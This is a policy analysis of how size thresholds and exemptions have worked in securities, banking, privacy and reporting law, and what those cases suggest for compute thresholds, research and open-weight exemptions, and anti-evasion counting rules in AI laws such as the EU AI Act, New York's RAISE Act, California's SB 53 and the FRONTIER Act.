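A size exemption gives firms a reason to stay small. Economists look for bunching, an unusual cluster of firms just below the threshold. They count the firms in each size band, fit a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold, and use it to estimate how many firms would otherwise be in the bands near it. If the estimate for the last band below the threshold is 250 firms and there are 300, about 50 firms have probably limited their growth to stay exempt.

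The bunching may have another cause, so researchers can check whether it was there before the rule existed. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, a study of the US audit rule described below, used about 161,000 yearly company figures to compare 1993–2002 with 2003–2015. Bunching also gives a rough estimate of what a rule costs companies. If an owner stops at 49 employees when 55 would be more profitable before counting the cost of the rule, the owner must expect the extra duties to cost more than the lost profit.

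The best-known case is France, where many labour laws start at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. It put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages are slow to fall and 1.3% if they adjust freely. The gap between those figures comes from the economic model, which is needed to estimate effects on the rest of the economy because bunching shows only how firms near the threshold behave.

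*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), a later paper by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, is more relevant to the worry about AI start-ups. It found that the share of firms that innovate drops just below the 50-employee threshold, and estimated that the rules reduce innovation in France by more than 5%.

Some of the bunching of French firms just below 50 employees may reflect underreporting rather than actual firm size. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (*Économie et Statistique*, 2010) found a much smaller cluster in payroll records than in tax records. Some firms had evidently passed 50 employees but reported fewer. A regulator that sees many training runs reported at just under 10^26 operations would likewise have trouble telling whether the runs were really that small, because developers supply the figures.

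### The Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine the controls too. A company's size is measured by its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold.

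The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, repeatedly postponed applying Section 404 to companies with a float below $75 million. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them from the section's outside audit requirement, as the accounting firm Marcum (2010) explained.

The main argument for the exemption is that much of an audit's cost is fixed. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces median audit fees for 2004. Among companies worth less than $75 million, those that filed internal-control reports paid 1.14% of their revenue and those that did not paid 0.79%. For companies worth more than $1 billion, the figures were 0.13% and 0.07%. Among companies that filed reports, the smallest paid almost nine times as large a share of revenue as the biggest. The difference between filers and non-filers, in percentage points, was also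 much wider for the smallest companies. In 2025, GAO found that compliance costs were 19% higher for non-exempt companies than for exempt ones, but its sample of 96 was too small to represent the whole market. Audit costs generally rose when a company lost its exemption.

Iliev, in *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010), used the threshold as a natural experiment, comparing small companies that had to comply with similar ones that could wait. Those that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, which was one aim of the law, but they also bore real costs, and on balance compliance reduced their market value. Share prices should reflect whatever investors gain from more reliable accounts, so this is fairly strong evidence that the rule left small companies' shareholders worse off, though it doesn't account for any benefit to the public.

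Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies deliberately kept their float below $75 million to qualify for the exemption. Compared with similar firms, they invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, published more bad news and reported lower earnings. Companies could also stay below the threshold by borrowing instead of selling shares, because debt doesn't count towards the float. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) warns that this is risky for small firms, which are already more likely to have heavy debts and go bankrupt.

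Other research finds that investors value the audits. A company that buys another may temporarily leave the new business out of its internal-control audit. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes a study in which share prices dipped when buyers did this, and dipped more when the acquired business was relatively large. The study covers companies making acquisitions, so it does not contradict Iliev's result for small firms.

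Since 2010 the exemption has grown. Congress freed most newly listed companies from the audit for up to five years in 2012, and the SEC freed many companies with less than $100 million in revenue in 2020. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the audit only of companies whose float has been at least $2 billion for two years in a row, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Adjusting the limit for inflation since 2002 would raise it to only about $135 million. Managers would still have to make their own assessment, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*.

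The SEC estimates that the change would exempt 80.8% of roughly 6,000 companies, but that these account for only 6.5% of the total float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Share of float is a reasonable way to judge an exemption from a rule that protects investors, since investors can lose only what they put in. A similar calculation would be misleading for a compute rule, because a small AI developer could do harm far out of proportion to its size.

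### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act also imposed stricter standards on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis. Many people, including Barney Frank, one of the act's two namesakes, thought $50 billion was too low. In 2018 Congress raised the figure to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide which standards to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed relaxed many of them in 2019.

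Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. Most of its deposits came from technology companies and exceeded the deposit insurance limit. The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed that weekend, and First Republic failed on May 1. All three had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

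The government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those above the insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading. This suggests that the failure of a bank of this size can endanger others.

Officials still disagree about how much the looser rules contributed. The Fed's review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first, but also its supervisors and the changes of 2018 and 2019. It calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors a clear violation to act on. Fed staff told the reviewers that under the new policy they were under pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

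Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes, rejected the claim that they helped cause the failure, and there are good arguments for his view. Supervisors already had 31 open warnings about the bank, so they had grounds to intervene. The Fed's stress tests of those years modeled recessions with very low interest rates, and would probably have missed a bank vulnerable to rising rates. A 17% increase in liquid assets would not have covered the run, in which customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning.

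The older rules might have forced Silicon Valley Bank to change course a year or two earlier, but they could hardly have saved it once the run began. The case is moderate evidence against the higher threshold and stronger evidence against relying on size alone. The bank's uninsured deposits and bonds made it dangerous, and a smaller bank with a similar balance sheet could have failed in the same way. Signature and First Republic are weaker examples because neither had a holding company, so some Dodd-Frank standards would never have applied to them.

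### The EU's exemption from record-keeping

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to record what personal data they use and why. Article 30(5) exempts those with fewer than 250 employees, unless their use of data is likely to put people's rights at risk, is "not occasional", or includes sensitive information such as health data or criminal records.

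Working Party 29, a group of national privacy regulators, explained the clause because so many companies asked about it. Any one of the three exceptions restores the duty to keep a record. A bakery that pays its ten employees every month uses their data more than occasionally, so it has to record that use. It can leave out occasional uses of data if neither of the other exceptions applies. The regulators thought keeping the record was unlikely to be a heavy burden for many small organisations, which may be why the clause survived for so long.

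In 2025 Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), conceded that the exemption "did not always achieve its goal", according to the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (2025). The European Commission had already proposed widening it. Within five months, the new limit rose from the 500 employees the Commission first mentioned to 750 in its May 2025 proposal, and then to the 1,000 that member states had agreed on by September, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of ‘small mid-caps’*.

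The European Parliament approved the package in late November 2026, leaving only formal adoption by the Council of member states, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The Commission had estimated that its original limits would create a new class of nearly 38,000 medium-sized companies, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). The higher limits may add more companies to that class.

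The Commission also proposed replacing the three exceptions with a single one, for data use likely to create a high risk. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 01/2025* (2025), the EDPB and the EU's own data-protection supervisor suggested that this change could matter more than the number of employees. The bakery was always under the employee limit, so it needed a narrower exception. The two bodies also objected that the Commission had not assessed the effect on fundamental rights, and asked why it had moved the limit from 500 employees to 750.

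AK Europa, which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, expected the package to cause a "massive erosion of data protection". Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, thought it would change "barely anything". Companies must still work out whether their use of data is high-risk. The agreed law also keeps the record-keeping duty for public authorities, and for organisations that must appoint a data-protection officer, unless the data use is incidental to their main business and unlikely to create a high risk. Roccia expects many exempt companies to keep records anyway, because they need them to comply with the rest of the law. If that is right, the reform will do little damage to privacy and save little money.

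An AI law could repeat the mistake by exempting small developers "unless their model poses a serious risk". Every start-up would then have to assess its model to find out whether it was exempt. A compute threshold avoids this because a developer can check it with simple arithmetic. But only some kind of risk test can cover a small firm with a dangerous model, so drafters who want such a test should keep the exception narrow and make the first check easy.

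### California's privacy thresholds

California's privacy act of 2018 applied to any business that had more than $25 million in yearly revenue, handled the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, or made at least half its revenue from selling personal data. Because websites routinely record information about visitors' devices, a site with 137 new visitors a day could reach 50,000 in a year and be covered by the law, even if it earned almost nothing.

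Voters corrected this with a ballot measure in November 2020. Since 2023 the limit has been 100,000 consumers or households, and devices no longer count, so a person who visits a site from a phone, a laptop and a tablet counts once instead of three times. The measure also required the revenue threshold to be adjusted for inflation every two years. In January 2025 the state raised it to $26.625 million, a 6.5% increase, although consumer prices had risen by about 25% since 2018.

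The drafters left the third test in place, so a company that earns its revenue mainly by selling personal data is covered however small it is. This test deals with dangerous small firms better than the GDPR's exceptions do, because a company knows where its revenue comes from. Legislators writing AI rules would have trouble finding an equivalent. One candidate is a test that covers firms whose main business is building models for designing biological sequences, since a firm's line of business is easier to establish than what its models can do.

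### Duties that large customers pass on

A firm that is exempt from a law may still have to do much of the work the law requires, because its customers are covered. The EU's sustainability reporting directive is a recent example. It requires large companies to publish information about their suppliers as well as themselves. Small suppliers often received disproportionate requests for data, even though the directive already limited what companies had to report about them, according to Mondaq's *The omnibus saga comes to an end for now*.

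In February 2026 the EU narrowed mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). The same reform added a "value-chain cap" that lets firms with fewer than 1,000 employees refuse information requests that go beyond a voluntary reporting standard. The cap is too new to judge, but a supplier that depends on one large customer may not dare to use it.

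Something similar could happen in AI. A large developer that has to pass a yearly audit might ask a small data supplier to be audited too, and a bank might refuse to buy from a start-up that has no safety framework. Legislators could limit the demands that companies justify by citing the law, but some of these requests would be sensible, because a supplier with poor security can give thieves a way into a large developer's systems.

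### How long a firm must be above the threshold

The period over which a law measures firms' size affects how easily they can avoid the law. The SEC measures a company's float once a year, on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that companies near the limit temporarily reduced their market value in the quarter when it was measured, partly by reporting lower earnings. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to do so.

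Longer periods make this harder and stop a firm from gaining duties because of one unusual year. The SEC has proposed a test of two consecutive years, and since 2020 French firms have generally had to stay above a threshold for five consecutive years before new duties apply.

The Fed classified banks by their average assets over four quarters and then gave them time to adjust, which had the drawback of delaying stricter rules for fast-growing banks. Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled in two years, but its first Fed stress test under the new rules was not due until 2024, the year after it failed. The same approach could delay rules for AI laboratories, which can grow even faster.

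The FRONTIER Act largely avoids both problems by adding up revenue and AI spending over 36 months. A company can't escape coverage by delaying a few payments past a cutoff date, and a laboratory that spends $1 billion in three months meets the spending test immediately. A firm that cuts back may remain covered for up to three years, which is a modest drawback if it still has the models it built.

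## Exemptions for open-source models and scientific research

Some compute rules exempt developers based on what they do with a model, regardless of the developers' size. The usual candidates for exemption are scientists who only study a model and developers who release a model's weights, the parameters produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. These exemptions could protect university laboratories and volunteer projects that cheaper computing would otherwise bring under the rules. But exempting models with released weights is risky because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them.

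### Research under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two research exclusions, both of which companies can use. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

If a university trains a model to study proteins and only its own scientists use it, Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts the model. If a hospital then uses the model to help diagnose patients, research is no longer its sole purpose. The case is harder if a professor puts the weights online for anyone to download. The Act treats free distribution as placing a model on the market if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", so the professor has to judge whether a university's upload is commercial.

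Read literally, Article 2(8) would also free a company from every duty until it releases its model, but the duty to notify the European Commission about a model above the compute threshold can arise months earlier. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers must notify the Commission while they are developing such a model. A company that relied on Article 2(8) to delay its notice would take a considerable risk.

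Stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on how these exclusions apply in areas such as pre-clinical research and product development, where a scientific project can gradually become a commercial one, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### Open-source models under the EU AI Act

Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The reasoning is that a published model already reveals much of what the documentation would contain. Developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

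To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A licence for "non-commercial use only" does not qualify, according to Digital4Planet. The developer also cannot make money from the model. European Commission (2025) guidelines treat this condition separately from the licence. Many models that their makers call open would fail one of these conditions.

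A model loses the exemption when it counts as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only from about 10^23 FLOP. The exemption therefore mostly helps developers whose training runs cost between $140,000 and $14 million, based on the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 FLOP.

A developer whose model exceeds the upper limit has to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer of an open model has to finish most of this work before release, while a company that sells access to a closed model can correct some mistakes afterward.

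I think 10^25 FLOP is a sensible place to end the exemption, because openness can replace paperwork about how a model works but not a test of whether the model helps people make weapons. The weakness is that the number is fixed, so as computing gets cheaper, a volunteer project could pass it and lose the exemption, unless the Commission accepted its model as an exception or had raised the threshold by then.

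The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left all three clauses unchanged. It restated a separate exemption under which people who publish tools and components under open licences don't need written agreements with the makers of high-risk AI systems. That exemption still does not cover general-purpose models.

### Universities in American laws

New York's RAISE Act exempts universities, but the 2026 amendments narrowed the exemption. The first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, did not count accredited colleges and universities, wherever they were, as "large developers" to the extent that they were doing academic research. The current clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1426. Exceptions* (2026), covers only accredited institutions in New York state and Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computing for the state's researchers.

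The change matters most for open models. MultiState points out that the law applies to models developed, deployed or operated in New York. If a university in Massachusetts published a frontier model and New Yorkers ran it, the university could be covered, while Columbia University would be exempt for the same research. Few universities could afford such a model today, but more could as computing gets cheaper.

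Accreditation is easy to check, but requiring it excludes researchers outside accredited colleges, such as those at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that publishes its models together with their training data. State universities may fall outside the law for a different reason. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization", so a public university could argue that the law does not apply to it.

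The first version also made the buyer the responsible developer if a university trained a model and then sold it with all the rights. The definitions in the 2026 amendment omit this rule and describe a frontier developer as someone who has trained a model or started to train one. A company that bought a finished model from an exempt university might therefore have no duties for it.

California has no broad exemption for universities, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes. The lack of an exemption matters more because the state's revenue test counts income unrelated to AI. Stanford University takes in several billion dollars a year, mostly for teaching, research and medical care, so training one model above 10^26 operations would make it a "large frontier developer" with the same duties as a major AI company.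 The FRONTIER Act has no university exemption either, but a university would also need $1 billion in AI spending over three years to reach the bill's heavier duties.

The lightest duties would be only a small burden on a university. California requires every frontier developer to publish a report of basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Researchers usually publish these already in a model card, a short document that accompanies a release, and under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a model card counts as compliance. Exempting universities from the framework and quarterly risk summaries would help them much more than exempting them from this report.

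### Open weights in American laws

Neither the California and New York laws nor the FRONTIER Act has a general exemption for open-weight models, but all three make some allowance for them. California and New York require large developers to secure only "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER Act refers to "nonpublic" ones. Without these qualifiers, a developer that published its weights would automatically break the security rule.

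All three also define "deploy" to exclude giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore share an unfinished model with a university for testing without first publishing a report. The exclusion also protects the researchers, because they don't have to prove that they are scientists.

The FRONTIER Act focuses more on the moment a model's weights are released. The U.S. House text lists such a release as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that had already sold access to the model would have to publish another report before or when it released the weights. That is reasonable, since a user with the weights can remove safeguards that the company could otherwise maintain.

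| Law or bill | Universities | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No special status; research exclusions apply to anyone | Exempt from two documentation duties unless the model is a systemic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Exempt for academic research if accredited and in New York | No general exemption; need not secure released weights |
| California SB 53 | No broad exemption | No general exemption; need not secure released weights |
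| FRONTIER Act | No exemption | No general exemption; release of weights can require a new report |

### Why published weights are a hard case

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts how the US government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. Officials could do this because users reached the models through Anthropic. If the company had published the weights, thousands of people could have kept running their own copies.

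The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have the same limit. An order to suspend a model would also apply to modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and ran them independently would probably be free to continue.

A researcher working with the developer would be in a worse position. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. The bill has no research exception, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce limit an order to particular people or uses. The Secretary could therefore let scientists keep studying how dangerous the model is.

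The benefits of open weights are also hard to replace. Outside scientists can examine a model's inner workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same model and study what happens when someone removes its safeguards. Small companies can adapt a published model for a fraction of the cost of training their own, which gives customers an alternative to the largest developers. A law requiring every frontier developer to be able to recall its model would in effect ban open releases.

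In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised on this conflict, as Biden's executive order required. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at the time or to rule out future restrictions. It proposed that the government monitor specific risks, set a threshold for each and prepare a response. It also warned that a ban would stop researchers from gathering some of the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified.

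NTIA based this on the models of 2024, so its view of the evidence now only weakly supports leaving open models alone. It is still right that restrictions work best before a dangerous ability appears in any open model, and that officials can use leading closed models as an early warning. NTIA called the delay between an ability appearing in closed models and in open ones the "policymaking runway". If the runway is six months and an agency needs a year to write a regulation, it will come too late.

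Officials have nevertheless tended to exempt open models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, because American export rules generally don't cover published information. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since guarding them would achieve little. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so the exemption for open models was never really tested.

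The White House framework of 2026 also reportedly covers only closed models. Under an executive order from June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. The White House has kept the framework secret, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers. De Mooy argues that officials should consider how a company plans to release a model, including whether it will publish the weights.

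Excluding open models makes sense in an export rule, because nobody can control the export of a file that is already on the internet. It makes much less sense in a review before release, which is the government's last chance to find a problem while only the developer has the weights.

### Fundamental research and export controls

American universities have relied on a research exclusion from export controls for four decades. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from open American science, and they pressed researchers to withdraw conference papers. President Ronald Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

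The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The government must classify the results of federally funded fundamental research if it wants to control them. Otherwise, it may not restrict the work unless a statute provides for it.

This puts the burden on the government, because scientists can publish unless an official decides that their project is dangerous enough to classify. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the policy still applied.

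Export regulations turned the idea into a legal exclusion, which researchers generally lose if they accept restrictions on publishing their results. A contract clause that lets a sponsor block a paper may therefore also mean that the university needs a licence before a foreign student can work on the project, because the rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export.

Such contract clauses became a common complaint after the September 2001 attacks. The Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations, which represents research universities, asked 20 institutions to record them over six months. *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2004) lists 138 cases in which a contract required approval before publication or limited the role of foreign researchers. Some of these restrictions came from companies that passed government terms on to university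 subcontractors. The organisations repeated the survey in 2007 and 2008 and found the problem had continued.

The surveys counted problems but not all the contracts without any, so they don't show how common the clauses were. They show that agencies could bypass a clear national policy through their contracts. Universities had to negotiate each clause, accept it or refuse the money. In 2010 the Defense Department instructed its officials not to restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute required it, and it later changed its standard contract clause to match.

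The exclusion also covers less than some scientists assume. It protects the results of open research, not all work done at a university. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices for drones and gave two foreign graduate students access to controlled data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake by assuming an exemption for academic work also covers a model from a company's confidential project.

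### Copyright law and encryption research

Congress gave researchers a much weaker exemption in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 forbids people to bypass technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201(g) allows this for encryption research, but only if the researcher:

- obtained the encrypted copy lawfully;
- needed to bypass the protection for the research;
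- first made a good-faith effort to get permission; and
- broke no other law, including the law against computer hacking.

A court also has to consider whether the researcher is suitably trained or employed, how they published the findings and whether they told the copyright owner. Each question seems reasonable, but together they mean that a researcher can't be sure whether the exemption applies until a judge has reviewed the whole project.

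The music industry invited the public to try to break its new copy-protection technologies, and a team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, defeated several of them. When the team prepared to present its paper in 2001, it received a letter warning of possible legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The researchers withdrew the paper, went to court and presented it that August, after the industry said it would not sue. The act's exemption for encryption research was little help, partly because some of the technologies were watermarks, hidden signals in the music, which may not have counted as encryption.

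Four years later, while studying copy protection on music CDs, Felten and Alex Halderman, then a graduate student, learned that Sony BMG's discs installed software that exposed customers' computers to attack. They held back their findings for several weeks while they consulted lawyers. Customers kept using the discs in the meantime, and another researcher disclosed the problem first.

Under the act, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2006 the Librarian allowed research on security flaws in protected CDs, and in 2015 allowed it on a broader list of devices that included cars, voting machines and some medical devices. In 2018 the Librarian removed the limits on types of device, and in 2021 dropped a condition that took the exemption away from researchers who broke any other law.

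These exemptions gradually became useful, but security research didn't get broad protection until 17 years after the act. The exemptions still expire unless the Librarian renews them, and they don't allow researchers to distribute the tools they use. In 2024 the Librarian rejected a proposed exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service and account bans, which a copyright exemption couldn't remove.

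### Which wording protected researchers

Researchers fared best when they could tell before starting whether the exemption applied. They needed lawyers when that depended on their motives, their qualifications or what others later did with the results.

| Wording | When a researcher knows the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The government must classify research or leave it alone | Usually before the work starts | Agencies added restrictions by contract |
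| Researchers ordinarily publish the results and have accepted no restrictions | When they sign the contract | One clause can remove the protection |
| Good faith, suitable training and an attempt to get permission | Perhaps only after a lawsuit | Companies could threaten researchers |
| A listed activity, allowed for three years | When the list appears | Late, and open to expiry |

By this standard, the "sole purpose" test in the AI Act is one of the weaker clauses, because a laboratory may know its purpose on the first day but not whether a hospital or company will want the model later. New York's test is clearer about who qualifies than about what counts as academic research, which could be a problem for projects that universities share with companies. The definition of "deploy" in the American laws works better for scientists who evaluate other people's models, because it places no duty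 on them to begin with.

Drafters could extend that approach to open models with a compute rule stating that downloading, running or testing published weights, or publishing the findings, creates no duties. The original developer would remain responsible for testing before release, and separate rules would still have to cover people who modify the model. The experience with NSDD-189 suggests adding a sentence to stop agencies from using grants and contracts to impose duties the law left out.

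## Rules against evasion and how they widen a law

A compute threshold gives developers just above it a reason to rearrange their training, or describe it differently, to keep the total below the threshold. Legislators respond with counting rules, which add together training runs, companies or models that would otherwise be counted separately. These rules can extend a law to developers who have never done a large training run.

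### Counting later training

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all count compute in nearly the same way:

counted compute = original training run + later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications

This prevents a company from relabelling the end of a run as fine-tuning. The state laws also apply before a run is finished. Under the California definitions published by Counsel Stack, someone who starts training a model is a frontier developer if the compute they have used, or intend to use, exceeds the threshold. A company that abandons a planned run halfway could therefore count as a frontier developer without having a frontier model.

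The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public, as well as the compute used for training itself. This includes data they discard, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

This can make a large difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates all its data with a model of the same size and keeps one token in ten, then for every token it keeps:

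generation: 10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter

training: 6 operations per parameter

The total is 26 instead of 6, so a developer whose training run used only 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the European threshold of 10^25. That isn't unfair to small firms, because the developer has paid for all of this computing. But a firm that counts only its training run could fail to realize that it is covered.

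The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or the training of separate reward models. Excluding safety tests matters because a developer near the threshold could otherwise stay exempt by testing less. The guidelines also accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, which helps developers who have to estimate before training is complete.

### A start-up that modifies an open model

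Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^23 of its own to adapt it for legal work. The added training is less than a thousandth of the total compute and costs about $140,000 at the earlier price of $140 million per 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Amount that matters | Threshold | Result for the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 1.201 × 10^26, the whole total | 10^26 | Possibly covered |
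| California and New York | 1.201 × 10^26 for the model; probably 10^23 for the developer | 10^26 | Probably not covered |
| EU guidelines | 10^23, the start-up's own share | 4 × 10^25, a third of the original | Not responsible for the model |
| SB 1047, final version | 10^23, the start-up's own share | 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | Not covered |

The modified model exceeds 10^26 under all three American laws and bills that count compute cumulatively. It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer. Like California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". This suggests that only the start-up's own compute matters, although a regulator could argue that the cumulative count applies here too.

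The U.S. House of Representatives text drops those words. It covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. A court could count only the entity's own computing, which would exempt the start-up, or all the computing used to train the model, which would cover it. On the second reading, someone who fine-tuned the same model on a single chip for three days, for about $140, might also be a frontier developer.

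The start-up would then owe the bill's basic reporting duties, though not an audit.

The sponsors may not have intended this. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the count includes the original run and any later "substantial modification", which suggests that minor fine-tuning should not matter. But the bill's definition of that term concerns how a developer deploys a model, which may involve no training. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for the term. Even if those criteria excluded the start-up's 10^23 operations, the original 1.2 × 10^26 would still exceed the threshold, so Congress needs to clarify the definition of a developer.

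### The EU's one-third rule and SB 1047

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission set the threshold this high so that most fine-tuning would not create new duties. Even the 14% that Heim and Koessler reported is well below it. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may qualify now but expects the number to grow.

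The one-third rule applies only to those other than the original developer. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the result is still the same model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. A large company therefore can't avoid responsibility by dividing its training into small modifications, and an unrelated start-up that modifies the model doesn't inherit the company's compute total.

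If an outsider doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk. The start-up in the example would still be far below that figure. A company that passes the one-third mark has to document only its own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, it must also notify the Commission and manage the risk.

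The main weakness of the one-third cutoff is that it rises with the size of the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the cutoff is 3.3 × 10^26, or about $470 million of computing. Yet a firm that spends $100,000 modifying a model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations could become responsible for it. The Commission argues that training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a relative threshold treats similar modifications alike. That is a good reason to use the threshold for dividing up paperwork, but it is less convincing for dangerous abilities, because a $400 million modification could add greatly to them whatever the size of the original model.

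SB 1047 avoided this problem by fixing its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, had no cost test for fine-tuning. The final version added a $10 million floor, but this would have made no difference for almost three years, because 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million at the price assumed here.

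### Adding affiliates together

A company could keep its revenue below a threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a separate subsidiary. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act prevent this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates' AI spending.

If a supermarket chain with $10 billion in yearly revenue bought control of a start-up that had trained a frontier model, the start-up would immediately become a large frontier developer under California's law, even if the chain did nothing else with AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, this would happen only if the combined group also met the bill's spending test. Counting the companies as one group makes sense when the parent can pay for compliance, but it could discourage start-ups from accepting a large investor.

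Neither New York's law nor the federal bill defines "control". A majority owner clearly has it, but it is unclear whether a cloud company with 30% of the shares and a board seat does. If a venture capital fund controls two AI start-ups, their revenues may count together even if they compete.

The federal definition also seems to contain a drafting mistake. New York's definition of affiliates includes companies linked "directly or indirectly", whereas the FRONTIER Act describes control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the federal wording covers a grandparent company but not a parent that owns the developer directly. A court might read the clause more sensibly, but Congress could fix it by copying New York's wording.

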